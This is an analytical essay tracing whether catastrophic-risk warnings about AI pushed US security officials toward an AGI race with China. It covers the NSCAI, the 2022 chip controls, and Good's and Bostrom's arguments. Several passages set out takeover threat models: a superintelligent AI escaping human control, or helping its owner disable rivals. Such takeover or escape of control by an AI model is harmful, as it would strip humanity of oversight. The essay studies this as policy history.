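# How catastrophic-risk framing fed national security interest in racing to AGI

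## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field. Neither term has an agreed test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reserves "AGI" for systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived, and many expect it within a decade.

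For more than twenty years, a loose network of researchers, donors and campaigners has warned that AGI could cause mass harm or slip out of human control. A machine that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, so in giving this warning they also tell people that AGI would be the most powerful technology ever built. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, urged Congress to fund a program to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Some readers thought the recommendation echoed the network's description of AGI.

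The strongest version of the claim is that warnings persuaded officials that AGI would be decisively powerful, and that officials concluded their own state must have it first. On this version, without the warnings Washington would have gone on treating AI as a useful commercial and military technology, and no commission would have asked for AGI by name. A weaker version holds that rivalry with China was pushing the United States toward a race anyway, and that the warnings supplied the language for the race and perhaps made it start earlier. Much of the evidence fits the weaker version just as well.

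### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Landau-Taylor (2025), a critic who had put the question to the network's leaders years earlier, makes the claim most bluntly in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He argues that campaigners are teaching Western governments that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful, and that a government which believes this "will drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate research to a halt. He thinks the United States has done the same with every powerful new technology for a century. He cites the AI companies as a precedent. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event of the Singularity Institute, the organisation of the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's arguments inspired the team that founded OpenAI.

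The precedent only partly supports Landau-Taylor's argument. An entrepreneur can start a company because of a belief, but a state has to shift budgets and persuade committees, and he names no official who changed their mind because of a warning. He also does not share the beliefs whose spread he describes, since he sees no good reason to expect AGI soon.

The AI Now Institute made a similar argument in 2025. It says existential-risk arguments portray flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. It says this has led to ever tighter export controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For the arms-race point, it cites an article by Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, and Triolo is a leading proponent of the claim. The agreement between these critics is therefore weaker evidence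 than two independent findings would be.

People inside the network began arguing about their own part as soon as the Commission published. They did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk, under a post by Larks (2024), *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. A commenter called sapphire wrote that "we contributed to this" and noted that many important people had read Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness*, published that June, had urged the United States to win the race. Sapphire added that the background work began before Aschenbrenner.

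Others did not accept it. Michael Dickens thought the Commission's recommendations were very bad but did not feel that he had contributed to them. The commenter akash agreed that Aschenbrenner had probably been influential, but asked whether anybody had made him write the chapter on beating China. akash also asked whether the community had ever produced work in favour of an arms race, since its consensus seemed to oppose one. Habryka replied that a good part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community, and doubted that the essay would exist without it.

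The two sides were partly answering different questions. Akash was asking what the community had recommended, and the defence is strong on that point. Sapphire and Habryka were asking what its ideas had made possible, and a person can be partly responsible for causing a policy he argued against.

### Four premises

Two ways of describing AI meet in this dispute. Catastrophic-risk framing describes advanced AI chiefly by its capacity to cause mass harm or escape human control. Rivalry framing describes it chiefly as a contest between states that one of them will win. Neither amounts to a case for racing on its own, because that case needs four premises:

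1. AGI gives decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to override the military and economic power of every rival.
2. Somebody can build it soon.
3. The rival is trying to build it.
4. Losing is worse than the dangers of hurrying.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the argument for decisive advantage from its advocates' own statements. On this account, AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress then no longer depends on human experts, so a small lead widens instead of closing. The leader uses that lead to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate, drone swarms, and missile shields that cancel a nuclear deterrent. It can then easily disarm its opponents and stop their AI programs by threat or by force. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in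 *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, treat the expectation of such an advantage as what drives an all-out race. Many people doubt that a leader could gain this advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts who expect spies to erase any lead.

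Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly.

The premise about the rival is a factual claim about China, and one can accept everything above and still reject it. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Sharmake, a commenter on the Forum, found very little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI and compared the Commission's proposal to the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians claimed in the late 1950s but that turned out not to exist.

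The warnings and the case for racing disagree on the remaining point, the comparison of dangers. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine", on which the first state to build superintelligence overpowers the rest, from an "extinction doctrine", on which humanity loses control of it. The two largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its builders can keep control. Whoever builds superintelligence first benefits only if they can control it. Otherwise nobody benefits, and hurrying only brings the disaster sooner. A person can therefore move from one doctrine to the other by changing that single belief.

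People who warn about AI's dangers usually supply the premises about its power and timing but dispute the one about hurrying. The premise about what China is doing and the conviction that defeat would be the worst outcome come from rivalry with China. These two sources sometimes overlap. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, both warns about AI's dangers and calls for export controls to keep democracies ahead.

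An invented example shows how someone can accept much of a warning about catastrophic risk and still reach the opposite conclusion. A researcher has half an hour with a defence official. She tells him that within five years a laboratory could build a system that breaks into any network and plans better than any general staff, that nobody knows how to keep it under control, and that governments should agree not to build it. The official knows little about control and supposes that engineers will manage, as they did with reactors. He has spent his career on China and does not expect Beijing to keep such an agreement. That evening he drafts a memo asking for money to build the system first. He understood the researcher and believed most of what she told him, but he replaced her premise about control with his own and added a premise about China that she never mentioned.

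Political scientists call part of what happens in that office securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to AI and examines whether describing ordinary commercial AI as an existential threat can get it treated as one. It gives a qualified answer, because such talk meets resistance wherever professionals' daily experience of the technology contradicts it. The catastrophic-risk and national security framings both present AI as this kind of threat, but they differ over who is in danger. The catastrophic-risk warnings are about humanity as a whole, but a defence ministry is responsible for one country, so its staff are likely to hear a threat to everyone as a threat to that country in particular.

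*Keep the Future Human*, an essay against racing to AGI, confidently asserts that this happens. It says that when certain military and security leaders discuss the technology behind closed doors, they ask "how do we get this first?" and not how to avoid the risks, but it cites no witness. The best available evidence of what such people believe is more mixed. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. The median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which summarises the results, and 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Sixty-one percent put the probability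 of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, and the foreword describes their preferred balance between speed and safety as tilted toward caution. As a group, these respondents expect AGI soon and take its dangers seriously but do not want to hurry, so those beliefs do not by themselves make an official want to race.

### Other candidate causes

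Officials could have reached the same view of AGI without hearing any warnings, by watching the models improve. A product that anyone can try may persuade people more than an essay does. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI news outlet Transformer, dates the Biden administration's growing concern with AGI to the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of the practitioners in the 2026 survey likewise said they had revised their predictions within the past few months.

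Company lobbying is another candidate explanation. The AI Now Institute calls the framing of a US-China arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that firms and officials take from this framing, that outrunning the adversary matters so much that states should drop rules which might slow their own developers. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) treats the warnings themselves as part of the sales effort, arguing that investors use talk of existential risk to present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty, and that AGI draws money and political attention because its promises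 are too far off for anyone to check.

The interest in racing may also come from an older habit. The United States was competing with China over technology before most officials had heard of AGI, and a government used to competing will tend to treat the next technology as a contest too. If this is the main cause, the warnings changed only what officials called the goal.

### Four kinds of evidence

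The best evidence would be an internal memo in which an official who had considered AI unimportant cites a warning about catastrophic risk, accepts its account of AGI, and recommends racing to build it. Such deliberations mostly stay secret, so the argument has to rest on weaker evidence.

Chronology can rule out some causes. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the warnings of 2023 did not start that fear. Chronology does not rule out earlier warnings, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book of warnings, in 2014. Nor does it show that warnings caused the official interest that came after them. ChatGPT alarmed researchers and interested officials in the same months, so official interest would have followed the public warnings even if no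 official had read one.

Shared wording or a citation links the listener more closely to the source. Triolo's Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces two ideas from AI-safety circles to the US government: that controlling computing hardware controls AI, and that the first to reach AGI gains a "decisive strategic advantage". That phrase is unusual enough that its appearance in Washington suggests some contact. But people can adopt a phrase without its original argument. Triolo notes that Bostrom used it when discussing open and closed AI development, not competition between great powers, so someone else applied it to that competition before it reached Washington. A missing citation proves little, because officials seldom cite their sources.

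Participants can describe things that no document records. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether raising the alarm might inspire people to speed up the very research they feared. Both already knew the objection and called that outcome entirely plausible. He wrote this down twelve years later, in a polemic, and it is evidence of what the people raising the alarm foresaw, not of what any official later concluded. The Forum commenters likewise knew what their community had written and whom it had mentored, but not who in government had been convinced. Accounts from the people who heard the warnings are rarer and more useful as evidence. According to *The New Yorker*, as relayed by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in funding; one official later decided that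 it was a sales pitch. The 2026 survey, supported by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, records what practitioners believe but not where they got those beliefs.

The closest thing to an experiment is to look at a case in which one of the causes is missing and see whether the result changes. The AI Now Institute describes such a case, although it draws a different lesson from it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to advance AI in general, because it hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. Fear of a rival was enough to launch a large state program without a public campaign about extinction. This is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, but it is not conclusive, because the program never set out to acquire AGI, and the warnings may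 explain why AGI was later chosen as the goal.

A newer comparison uses individuals instead of countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a representative sample of 2,000 people. Those who knew AI applications better attached more importance to American leadership, but they worried no more than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from wider attitudes to China rather than fears about AI. That inference is reasonable for the public, but the respondents were not officials, and familiarity with ChatGPT or self-driving cars is a poor measure of exposure to warnings about AI. Historical cases do involve officials, but there are few such cases, and they always differ in more than one respect.

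## AI rivalry in American strategy and research before 2023

American policy between 2018 and 2022 is close to a test of what rivalry with China could produce without warnings about catastrophic AI risk. Some people in Washington already knew Bostrom's argument, but the public campaign about extinction did not begin until 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. If officials in those years already wanted to beat China at AI, rivalry was enough to make them want that, though it might not have been enough to make them want AGI.

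### A national plan to win at AI

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body separate from the US-China Commission, to recommend how the country should develop AI for its security and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. It delivered a final report of more than 750 pages in March 2021.

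Its main message, in Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, was that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI widely by 2025, and a new White House council to run a national technology strategy. They asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and about $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. Defense One (2021) reported a target of $32 billion a year for non-defence research by 2026. Schmidt and Work expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and compared it to the interstate highways, to which Eisenhower and Congress committed $10 billion in 1956.

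The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) considered China an equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, and thought it could overtake the United States within a decade. The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) says that China had had a national AI plan since 2017, supported favoured companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, and acquired foreign knowledge through investment, recruitment and espionage. It also says that China's military hoped to use AI to leap past American conventional strength. The commissioners' deeper objection was to China's government. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the NSCAI's chapter on China, they wrote that Chinese technical progress would not worry them on security grounds if a single-party authoritarian regime did not lead the country.

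They also explained in the draft why they thought winning mattered so much. A company with more users would collect more data, train better algorithms on it, offer a better product and so attract still more users, until a few companies dominated. If those companies were Chinese, Beijing could harvest other countries' data and put pressure on their governments. As in the argument for decisive advantage, a lead widens by itself. But this lead is in market share, and it gives the winner leverage over other countries, not the power to disarm every rival.

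The NSCAI recommended "targeted disentanglement" from China in sensitive sectors rather than a complete break, along with a regular high-level dialogue on science and technology. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed separate talks on AI weapons, where the two sides could discuss testing and doctrine apart from their wider disputes. The commissioners also wanted a clear public commitment that only humans would authorise nuclear launches.

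### What the NSCAI wrote about AGI

The January draft discusses AGI in one paragraph of a background chapter on the state of the technology, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The paragraph comes at the end of a list of research frontiers, after low-power chips and commonsense reasoning. It explains that existing systems have narrow competence, while people carry skills from one task to another. It says that "some researchers" use the phrase artificial general intelligence for the goal of getting past this narrowness, and notes a debate over whether that would take specific breakthroughs or steady progress along several dimensions of skill.

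The drafters then say that more general AI would have an enormous economic, social and security impact if anyone achieved it, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They conclude that the United States "should not shy away" from studying more general AI and working toward it as a long-term goal. As evidence that companies were working on AGI, they cite lists of them in two articles on popular technology websites.

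The NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the published version of the chapter, keeps the heading and opening sentence. The final report also acknowledges that AGI could be dangerous and calls for research on value alignment, which aims to make an AI system's goals match human ones. Schmidt and Work's letter asking for the money does not mention AGI.

By March 2021, a commission with direct access to Congress and the president had written that AGI would be enormously important and possibly dangerous, but it did not propose a crash program to build it. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that believing in AGI's power leads officials to want it first. The commissioners held a mild form of that belief and saw an intense rivalry with China, yet they focused on getting existing AI into government. The obvious explanation is that they forecast AGI to be "decades" away.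 Few of them may also have cared about the paragraph on AGI.

At least one commissioner listed in the NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, Jason Matheny, cared about catastrophic risk. He had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and in 2007 had published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction. He may have influenced the passage on alignment, though the report does not record who proposed what. The executive summary uses the phrase "race for AI supremacy", but says this race is unlike the race to the moon because AI is not a single breakthrough.

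### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring exporters to get a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most powerful chips for AI. The rule went well beyond any earlier US effort to limit Chinese computing. It applied to chips that met two thresholds, one for how much calculation they could do and the other for how fast they could exchange data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large AI models, met both, and so did its successor.

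The department also restricted sales of chips and components for Chinese supercomputers, and sales of American equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory. It barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without a licence, which forced some engineers to leave their jobs in China. The Biden administration and its successor later revised these rules several times.

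The department said the controls were needed because the Chinese state could use the hardware to build autonomous military systems and advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and more accurately, and to commit human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. It did not cite AGI as a reason.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking three weeks earlier in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). Schmidt had founded the host, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to carry on the NSCAI's work. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted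 "as large of a lead as possible".

Under a sliding scale, China may buy better chips each time American companies improve theirs, so the gap stays about the same. The October rule used fixed thresholds, so the gap between what Americans could use and what China could buy would grow every year as American chips improved. This was tougher than the goal the NSCAI had set in its *Final Report*, which was a lead of at least two generations in microelectronics.

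Seeking the largest possible lead would appeal to somebody who expected AGI soon, but the reason Sullivan gave was that chips mattered to every future weapon and industry. He said that computing, biotechnology and clean energy would matter most in the coming decade, and he listed AI under computing, alongside microelectronics and quantum information. He called the three fields "force multipliers" and never mentioned AGI or the risk of losing control of AI. He mentioned the Manhattan Project only to say that it had cost less in real terms than the $52 billion for semiconductors in that summer's CHIPS Act.

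Sullivan also cited the restrictions Western governments had placed on technology sales to Russia after it invaded Ukraine, which he said had forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary's military over time as well as deny it particular goods. In *Jake Sullivan*, a later interview with ChinaTalk, he recalled having believed from the beginning that competition between the United States and China was a defining feature of modern geopolitics. Neither his argument for export controls nor this recollection depends on a warning about AI.

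### Who shaped the controls

Critics such as Triolo and the AI Now Institute think that ideas about AI risk mattered more than officials' speeches suggest. Some officials did have ties to AI-risk funding. In 2019 Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also paid for much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI. CSET researchers studied the chip supply chain and showed how heavily China depended on a few foreign makers of equipment. Several then joined the Biden administration. Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House from 2021, and Tarun Chhabra, who had been a senior fellow at CSET, ran the National Security Council's technology office. Saif Khan, who wrote many of CSET's chip studies, also joined the council's staff. People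 from CSET were therefore in a position to design the controls, and they brought its research on the chip supply chain with them.

The government, however, was already willing to restrict China's access to chip technology. The Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and in 2020 it cut the telecoms company Huawei off from chips that foreign factories made with American tools. In 2021 the bipartisan NSCAI proposed coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment. Chhabra had earlier worked in foreign policy, much of it on China, and the arguments in CSET's chip studies were mainly about military competition and human rights. A foundation's grant to the centre does not show that everyone there shared the foundation's worries. Matheny left the White House to run RAND in the summer of 2022, before the rule appeared.

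The rule's design is more interesting evidence than the careers, but it fits two purposes. Its threshold for data transfer between chips covers those that work well in large clusters, which companies use to train large AI models. Somebody who believed that computing power drives AI progress would set the threshold there. The same threshold also covers the chips needed to simulate nuclear explosions, which takes many fast chips working together, and the Commerce Department named nuclear weapons among its concerns.

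On this record, the people with ties to AI-risk organisations probably helped make the chip controls more precise, and perhaps brought them forward, but Washington would probably have restricted the chip trade even without them. Even if their private worries about AI were decisive, the policy they helped write was meant to slow China down, and the American government adopted it in 2022 without trying to build AGI.

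### Researchers who saw a race coming

Some of the clearest early warnings about an AI race came from people who also worried about catastrophic risk. In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped run the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. When they wrote the paper, China had announced its 2017 AI plan, and politicians and journalists were already describing AI as a race.

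Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way. A government that hears that its rivals are racing may treat their ordinary research as a threat and start racing itself, which gives its rivals reason to do the same. Talk of a race also makes careful deliberation and the sharing of research look like ways to lose. If a real race followed, competitors would be tempted to cut corners on safety, and the risk of armed conflict would rise. Whoever won might hold a dangerous amount of power. The two researchers urged their colleagues to describe AI in terms of shared benefits and cooperation instead.

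Washington did not take the advice. Three years later, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we should embrace the AI competition", although they hoped that countries might race together toward goals such as vaccines. To the AI-risk community's credit, the 2018 paper shows that some of its members saw the danger early and tried to prevent it. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were objecting to the language of rivalry, which was a different problem from the possibility that describing AI as catastrophically powerful might also attract governments.

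John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas came closer to that problem two years later in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asked how anyone could tell when AGI was a "Manhattan Project" away. They defined AGI as broad, flexible AI that at least matches humans in every cognitive domain. Their central idea was that money can speed up some kinds of research much more than others. If the US government had spent 40% of national income on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know which problems to give to engineers. By 1942 they did, and thousands of people could work on separate parts of the task at once.

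Levin and Maas used the term "runway" for the corresponding period in AGI development, when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and a state can reach AGI within a few years by paying for a huge engineering effort. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of American GDP, which Levin and Maas converted to roughly $80 billion a year. The NSCAI's target of $32 billion a year was already substantial by comparison, but the NSCAI wanted to spend the money across the whole field of AI rather than on building a single machine.

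They proposed several signs that the runway had arrived. Researchers would have broken AGI into well-defined problems and would be able to predict how much performance would improve with more computing power and data. Progress would depend more on capital than on rare insights, several approaches would be available in parallel, and experiments would give quick results. Outsiders could also watch for a laboratory suddenly raising far more money or a government turning nationalistic about AI research, since either might know something that others did not.

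In 2020 Levin and Maas saw little sign that states believed AGI was close. American and Chinese strategy focused on AI below human level, and there was "scant indication" that either government feared a surprise from the other's AGI. They thought AGI would most likely require more basic research first, but they took seriously the possibility that enlarging systems like OpenAI's GPT-3 would be enough on its own. In that case, the runway for a sprint to AGI had already begun, and either governments had not noticed or at least one had secretly started sprinting.

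Levin and Maas expected states to shift suddenly from cooperating to racing. While AGI looked distant, a state would gain little by refusing to cooperate, because the immediate rewards were things like better cyberweapons. Once a state believed that it could sprint to AGI, it would reason that its rival could too and start at once, even if it had no wish to dominate anyone. In this account, a technical change starts the race. The prediction was conditional on officials understanding what AGI meant, but they could learn that from a company's results as easily as from a warning about its dangers.

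The October 2022 export controls show how hard the paper's signs are to interpret. One of those signs is an abrupt nationalistic turn in AI policy, so a reader that month might have concluded that Washington had seen a clear path to AGI, though Sullivan's reasons for the controls suggest that it had not.

Levin and Maas knew that such a checklist might help a government decide when to race. They judged that asking the question openly was worth the risk, since states would otherwise guess at the answers in private. They also took the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" from Bostrom and applied it to what a state would gain by abandoning cooperation on AI. Someone in the AI governance field had therefore connected the idea to competition between governments by 2020, though it is unknown whether any official read the paper.

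The stated purpose of the Reagan-era Strategic Computing Initiative was to advance AI in general, but in a footnote Levin and Maas describe it as a pursuit of "what we would now call AGI" by officials who misjudged how close it was. If that description is right, fear of Japan helped to produce a state program with something like AGI as its goal four decades before the Commission's proposal, and without a campaign about extinction.

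### The four premises at the end of 2022

Because of the rivalry with China, American strategists by then accepted most of one premise, that the rival is trying to build the technology. They firmly believed that China wanted to lead the world in AI, but unlike Altman in 2017, they did not claim that it was racing to AGI.

Officials had also largely accepted that losing would be worse than hurrying, but the dangers of haste they had considered were fairly small. The NSCAI worried about brittle systems, accidental escalation and a loss of public trust, and concluded that delay would leave a later generation to fight a modern adversary with old tools. Nobody had asked it to weigh falling behind China against a serious chance of human extinction, so its conclusion does not show how it would have judged that tradeoff.

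Strategists believed in a weaker form of decisive advantage. They expected AI to strengthen a country's economy, armed forces and influence all at once, and Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, which was somewhat more than wanting to be ahead. Researchers such as Bostrom, Levin and Maas held the stronger idea that one machine could let its owner override every other power.

Official strategy did not assume that anybody could build AGI soon. What the NSCAI's own people did later suggests how much this mattered. *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (2024), published by SCSP, Schmidt's successor organisation, treated AGI as on its way. In January 2025, SCSP's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* called for "moonshot" programs modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. The rival was the same as in 2021, but AGI had moved from the end of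 a list of research topics to the competition America had to win. In between, ChatGPT, the extinction warnings and the AI companies' own forecasts had all reached Washington.

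## The 2023 extinction warnings and the Senate's AI forums

The belief that AGI would let its owner override everyone else grew out of an older argument about people and machines that did not involve countries. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague, explained in 1965 how this could happen.

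Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money.

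Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests that Good hoped for help with the nuclear arms race and the other dangers of the Cold War. Good wrote that people would need no further inventions only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition later writers often leave out. Five years later, Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

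By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in that opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Good had wanted the machine early when he trusted it, and he later expected rivalry between countries to bring it even though he no longer did. People still draw both conclusions from his argument.

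### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Good's argument does not specify who would own the machine. Bostrom took up that question in *Superintelligence*, asking whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely.

Bostrom's reasoning starts with an equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). At first the effort comes from the project's staff and researchers elsewhere. As the system becomes more capable, it does more of this work itself, and at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than all the people combined. If the difficulty stays constant after that, growth is exponential, because each gain in intelligence increases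 the effort proportionally.

If the difficulty falls as the system improves, growth is faster still. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, people have been doubling a system's ability every 18 months when it reaches the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times more capable. He did not offer these figures as a forecast, and he expected physical limits to slow the process eventually.

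He then compared the length of such a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and in the other superpower contests he looked at, such as those to launch satellites and build hydrogen bombs, the gap ranged from one month to five years. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time and none will dominate.

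Between these extremes, a modest lead can be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12. The rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15, so the leader has at least three months to disable it.

Bostrom's historical comparison was the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He thought the United States might have been able to turn it into lasting control, either by threatening a first strike or by bargaining for a strong world government. The United States tried a version of the bargaining approach in 1946, but Stalin refused. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to hesitate less than a government would, because it might not share human caution about risking everything on one gamble.

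Some early readers of the book doubted its claims about decisive advantage. In an online reading group's comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant called the Manhattan Project "our canonical example" of such an advantage. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that a few atomic bombs would not have finished it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that even if a project with a billion dollars became 10,000 times more productive, it would still account for only a modest share of world output, and governments could seize its assets by force. He accepted that a sudden jump in ability might give decisive advantage if it took the world by surprise, but saw little reason to expect such an advantage otherwise.

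Christiano's objection is much weaker when the project belongs to a superpower. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output and has the armed forces to protect what it builds, so it would need a far smaller jump than a company would to gain a decisive advantage. The idea therefore became easier to believe when people applied it to states.

### What Bostrom expected of races and governments

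Bostrom did not conclude that anyone should race. He pointed out that fear of a competitor is enough to start a race even if there is no competitor, as when the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed Germany was close to one. In his model of an AI race, each team chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. When all the teams are equally able, whoever takes the fewest precautions wins, so every team takes none. More competitors and better information about who is ahead both make the race more dangerous. If the competitors are countries, they might go to war, because the one falling behind has a reason to attack before it loses, and the leader, seeing this, has a reason to strike first.

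*Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's notes on the chapter, points out that a team that wins by ignoring safety may take over a ruined world, so self-interest alone should lead it to spend something on precautions. In the same notes, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly, because customers may prefer safe AI. Bostrom's remedy was early collaboration under a "common good principle", by which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

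Bostrom (2017) returned to the subject in an article on open AI research. He imagined one safety method that takes six months to install once the rest of the system is ready, and another that makes the system run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead of its rivals could use both and keep its lead, but one with rivals close behind would lose the lead by using either. Bostrom meant this as a reason to avoid close races, but a reader who trusts their own country can also take it as a reason to get as far ahead as possible. His example of a leader with room for caution was a large coalition with "a sizeable lead in technology or computing power".

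Bostrom also predicted how governments would respond, in a passage that Carrigan (2023) quotes in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. He thought that intelligence agencies were paying little attention in 2014, presumably because almost nobody expected superintelligence soon. Once prestigious scientists commonly believed that it might be close, he expected the agencies to start watching researchers and states to nationalise any project that made enough progress. He thought political leaders might regulate or outlaw civilian work if they took the danger seriously. Carrigan finds this politically naive because it assumes that technology firms were not already tied to the national security state.

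Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom wrote that private citizens could do the most to reduce the danger while states remained oblivious to it. He also recalled that the Manhattan Project began after the physicist Leó Szilárd, working through a colleague, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. So nine years before the public warnings, Bostrom had described how scientists' alarm could get governments involved, without assuming that governments would try to stop the work.

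### The two public warnings of 2023

In March 2023 many prestigious scientists said publicly that the danger might be close. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

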